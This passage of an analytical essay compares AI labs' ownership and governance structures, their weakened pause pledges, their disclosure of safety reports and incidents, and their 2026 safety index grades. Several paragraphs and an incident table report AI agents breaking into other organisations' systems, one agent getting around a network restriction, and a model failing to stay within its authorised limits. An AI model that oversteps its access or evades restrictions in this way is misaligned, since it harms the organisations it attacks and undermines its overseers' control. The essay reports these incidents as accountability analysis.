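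Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called this last route a "failsafe" in case the company's experiment went wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The required majority rose over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 85 percent of the voting power from a year after the Trust's powers had fully phased in, under the charter that applied before Anthropic went public.

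The 2026 IPO gave the founders much more formal power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders own a company whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

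The Trust's majority on the board also depends on a director whom the Trust cannot appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The Trust alone elects three directors, and shareholders elect three more in votes the founders control. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, will sit on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

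Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would need four of the seven directors to do it, and they can choose only three without the founders' agreement. The structure keeps outside investors from overruling the people who run the company, but on many questions it depends on those people's values, much as DeepMind's safety came to depend on Hassabis.

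The founders also have money at stake. At the opening price of $111.50, Dario Amodei's reported 245 million shares, which may include options, were worth about $27 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but a fifth of his stake would be worth more than $5 billion. The trustees, by contrast, would lose no money if Anthropic delayed a profitable model.

### How xAI dropped its public purpose

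Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025, citing state records, that the company had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. Nobody had bought xAI, and few people noticed the change for over a year.

In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network. SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* now calls the lab SpaceXAI. SpaceX went public that June in an offering that concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The lab's corporate owner changed, but Musk remained in charge. xAI no longer had its public-purpose status by the time of the first merger, so neither merger removed it.

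A company's legal purpose is weak protection if the people it is meant to restrain can remove it. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed a public benefit corporation to become a normal company by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter requires more. OpenAI's charter does require more, because the foundation must approve any change to the mission.

### What would survive a change of control

The table shows what a buyer would face at each lab. Xai's row describes what happened.

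| Lab | Who can change its structure | If somebody bought the company | If somebody hired most of its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's directors, after notice to attorneys general | The foundation could refuse; California would get 21 days' notice | The foundation would control a company without its team |
| Anthropic | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading; the Trust for some changes | The founders could block a shareholder vote | The Trust would elect directors of a company without its team |
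| xAI | Musk | Its public purpose had gone before the mergers | No special protection |

OpenAI's protection from a takeover has had one public test, in February 2025, when Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's control of the company and the non-profit's board refused. If the foundation wanted to sell, the attorneys general would be the main obstacle. Safety conditions could continue under a new owner if the foundation or a court insisted on them.

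Anthropic told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That obstacle may not apply to a merger the founders wanted. Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust receives advance notice of certain important decisions, which does not give it the right to block them. The Standard reports that even if the Trust's special share passed to someone uninterested in the mission, directors would have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But a new owner with enough votes might change those provisions.

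A licence-and-hire deal would get around both structures. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees in 2023, four months before it hired Inflection's, and the effect would have been much the same. OpenAI's foundation might be able to stop a very broad licence by treating it as a sale of material assets, but it can't forbid employees to resign.

### Pledges to pause

A pledge to stop developing a dangerous model probably requires a lab to give up more than any other commitment it can make. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

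A lab that stops alone may only lose the market to less careful rivals, which is a serious reason for the change. But the original pledge mattered mainly because it would apply when stopping hurt the lab, and stopping hurts most in a close race.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also weakened their positions, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. Two of the four companies have never been sold, and the other two run their AI labs inside a much larger business. All four retreated, so labs can weaken their safety commitments without being sold.

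Later in 2026, the labs acted more cautiously than their weakened pledges required. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents had broken into another company's systems, Axios reported. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another incident, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic, too, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

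These pauses are good evidence that an independent lab can accept delay and lost revenue, but weaker evidence that its structure works. This is because OpenAI acted after its models had caused trouble, and a parent company worried about lawsuits might have done the same. It is also unclear whether the foundation's safety committee had any part in the decisions.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would not give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, found in the prospectus that Anthropic would invite outside evaluators in on its own but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. The two positions may be compatible if Anthropic would delay an unsafe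 model but not a safe one that speeds up the race, though investors and the public will find out only when a delay becomes expensive.

### Safety reports and disclosure of incidents

Google DeepMind's main published commitment is its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection and describes how the lab will test for them. The Future of Life Institute credited a recent update for covering manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside Google, but found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

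A framework of this kind is useful to outsiders only if the lab reports the results. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by calling the March version experimental, although the public could already use it. That August, Time reported, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitment at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about its testing.

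OpenAI, which had no parent company, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. Like Google, it used a label to explain why its usual practice did not apply. Google's hurry to catch up with OpenAI may therefore not fully explain Google's departure from its usual practice.

Several labs' models also broke into real organisations' systems during testing in 2026, which gives another way to compare their openness.

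| Lab | Incident | What the public learned, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and published a full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations in tests going back to April | Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July |
| OpenAI | An agent got around a network restriction, 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September |

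The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage of it, the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency, and the September dates from the Press Trust of India. No well-known public report describes a comparable incident at Google DeepMind, which may have had none, failed to notice one or kept it private.

These dates make OpenAI look faster to disclose than Anthropic, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The victim in OpenAI's case had already gone public, so staying silent would have been hard. Anthropic's delay looks worse if it knew about the breaches in April than if it discovered them in July. A fair measure would count from the day each lab found out and include incidents that labs never disclosed.

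### The latest safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare labs. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert judged the companies against an absolute standard and decided how to weigh the indicators. Their scores were averaged on the American grading scale, where an A is 4.0.

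| Lab | Position | Overall | Score | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | Independent | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | In-house lab | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Independent | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Backed by its founder's hedge fund | F | 0.47 | F |
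| Mistral | Independent | F | 0.33 | F |

The two highest grades and the lowest all went to labs that nobody has bought. If DeepSeek counts as independent, the five independent labs average 1.32 and the four inside larger companies average 1.21. That 0.11-point difference is small compared with the gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral. Moving DeepSeek to the other group changes the averages to 1.54 and 1.06, so the comparison depends too much on one debatable classification to show much about the effect of ownership.

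The grades also partly reflect how willing companies are to talk to the institute. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Mistral said the method did not suit companies that let users download and modify their models.

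Even the top-ranked labs did badly on existential safety, the area most relevant to a safety mission. In this area, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. The evidence stops in early June, so the grades do not reflect the summer's incidents or the pauses that followed.

### What so few labs can show

Even if both independent labs had kept their pledges to pause and both labs inside larger companies had dropped theirs, this would be weak evidence that independence mattered. Two failures distributed at random among four companies would fall on that pair one time in six. Researchers also couldn't choose which labs stayed independent, as they can choose which patients receive a drug in a medical trial.

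Labs were sold for reasons that may also affect safety. DeepMind sold itself in 2014 partly because it needed computing power, and Inflection's deal followed its failure to attract enough users. Labs short of money may be more likely both to find a buyer and to cut corners on safety, which would make acquired labs look worse even if their buyers did no harm. Buyers might also prefer labs whose founders care less about safety, since those founders would ask for fewer restrictions.

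The effects of leadership are just as hard to separate from those of ownership. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, while Google accepted similar ones, but so did OpenAI, which was also independent, so independence alone does not explain the refusal. It may have had more to do with the views of Anthropic's founders than with the absence of a parent company, and those founders might have negotiated a strong promise if they had sold.

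A lab's conduct after a sale can change for reasons other than the sale. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F in the half-year when SpaceX acquired it, but the acquisition may not explain the drop, because DeepSeek's grade fell by the same amount over the same period without one. Between 2014 and 2026, competition became much fiercer for every lab, and California and the European Union introduced rules that applied regardless of who owned the company.

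The ideal comparison for today's Google DeepMind is a DeepMind that turned Google down, which nobody can observe. OpenAI is a poor substitute because Musk and his co-founders started it partly to stop Google from dominating AI after it bought DeepMind. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without the 2014 sale, OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist, and an independent DeepMind would have faced different, perhaps less hurried, competitors.
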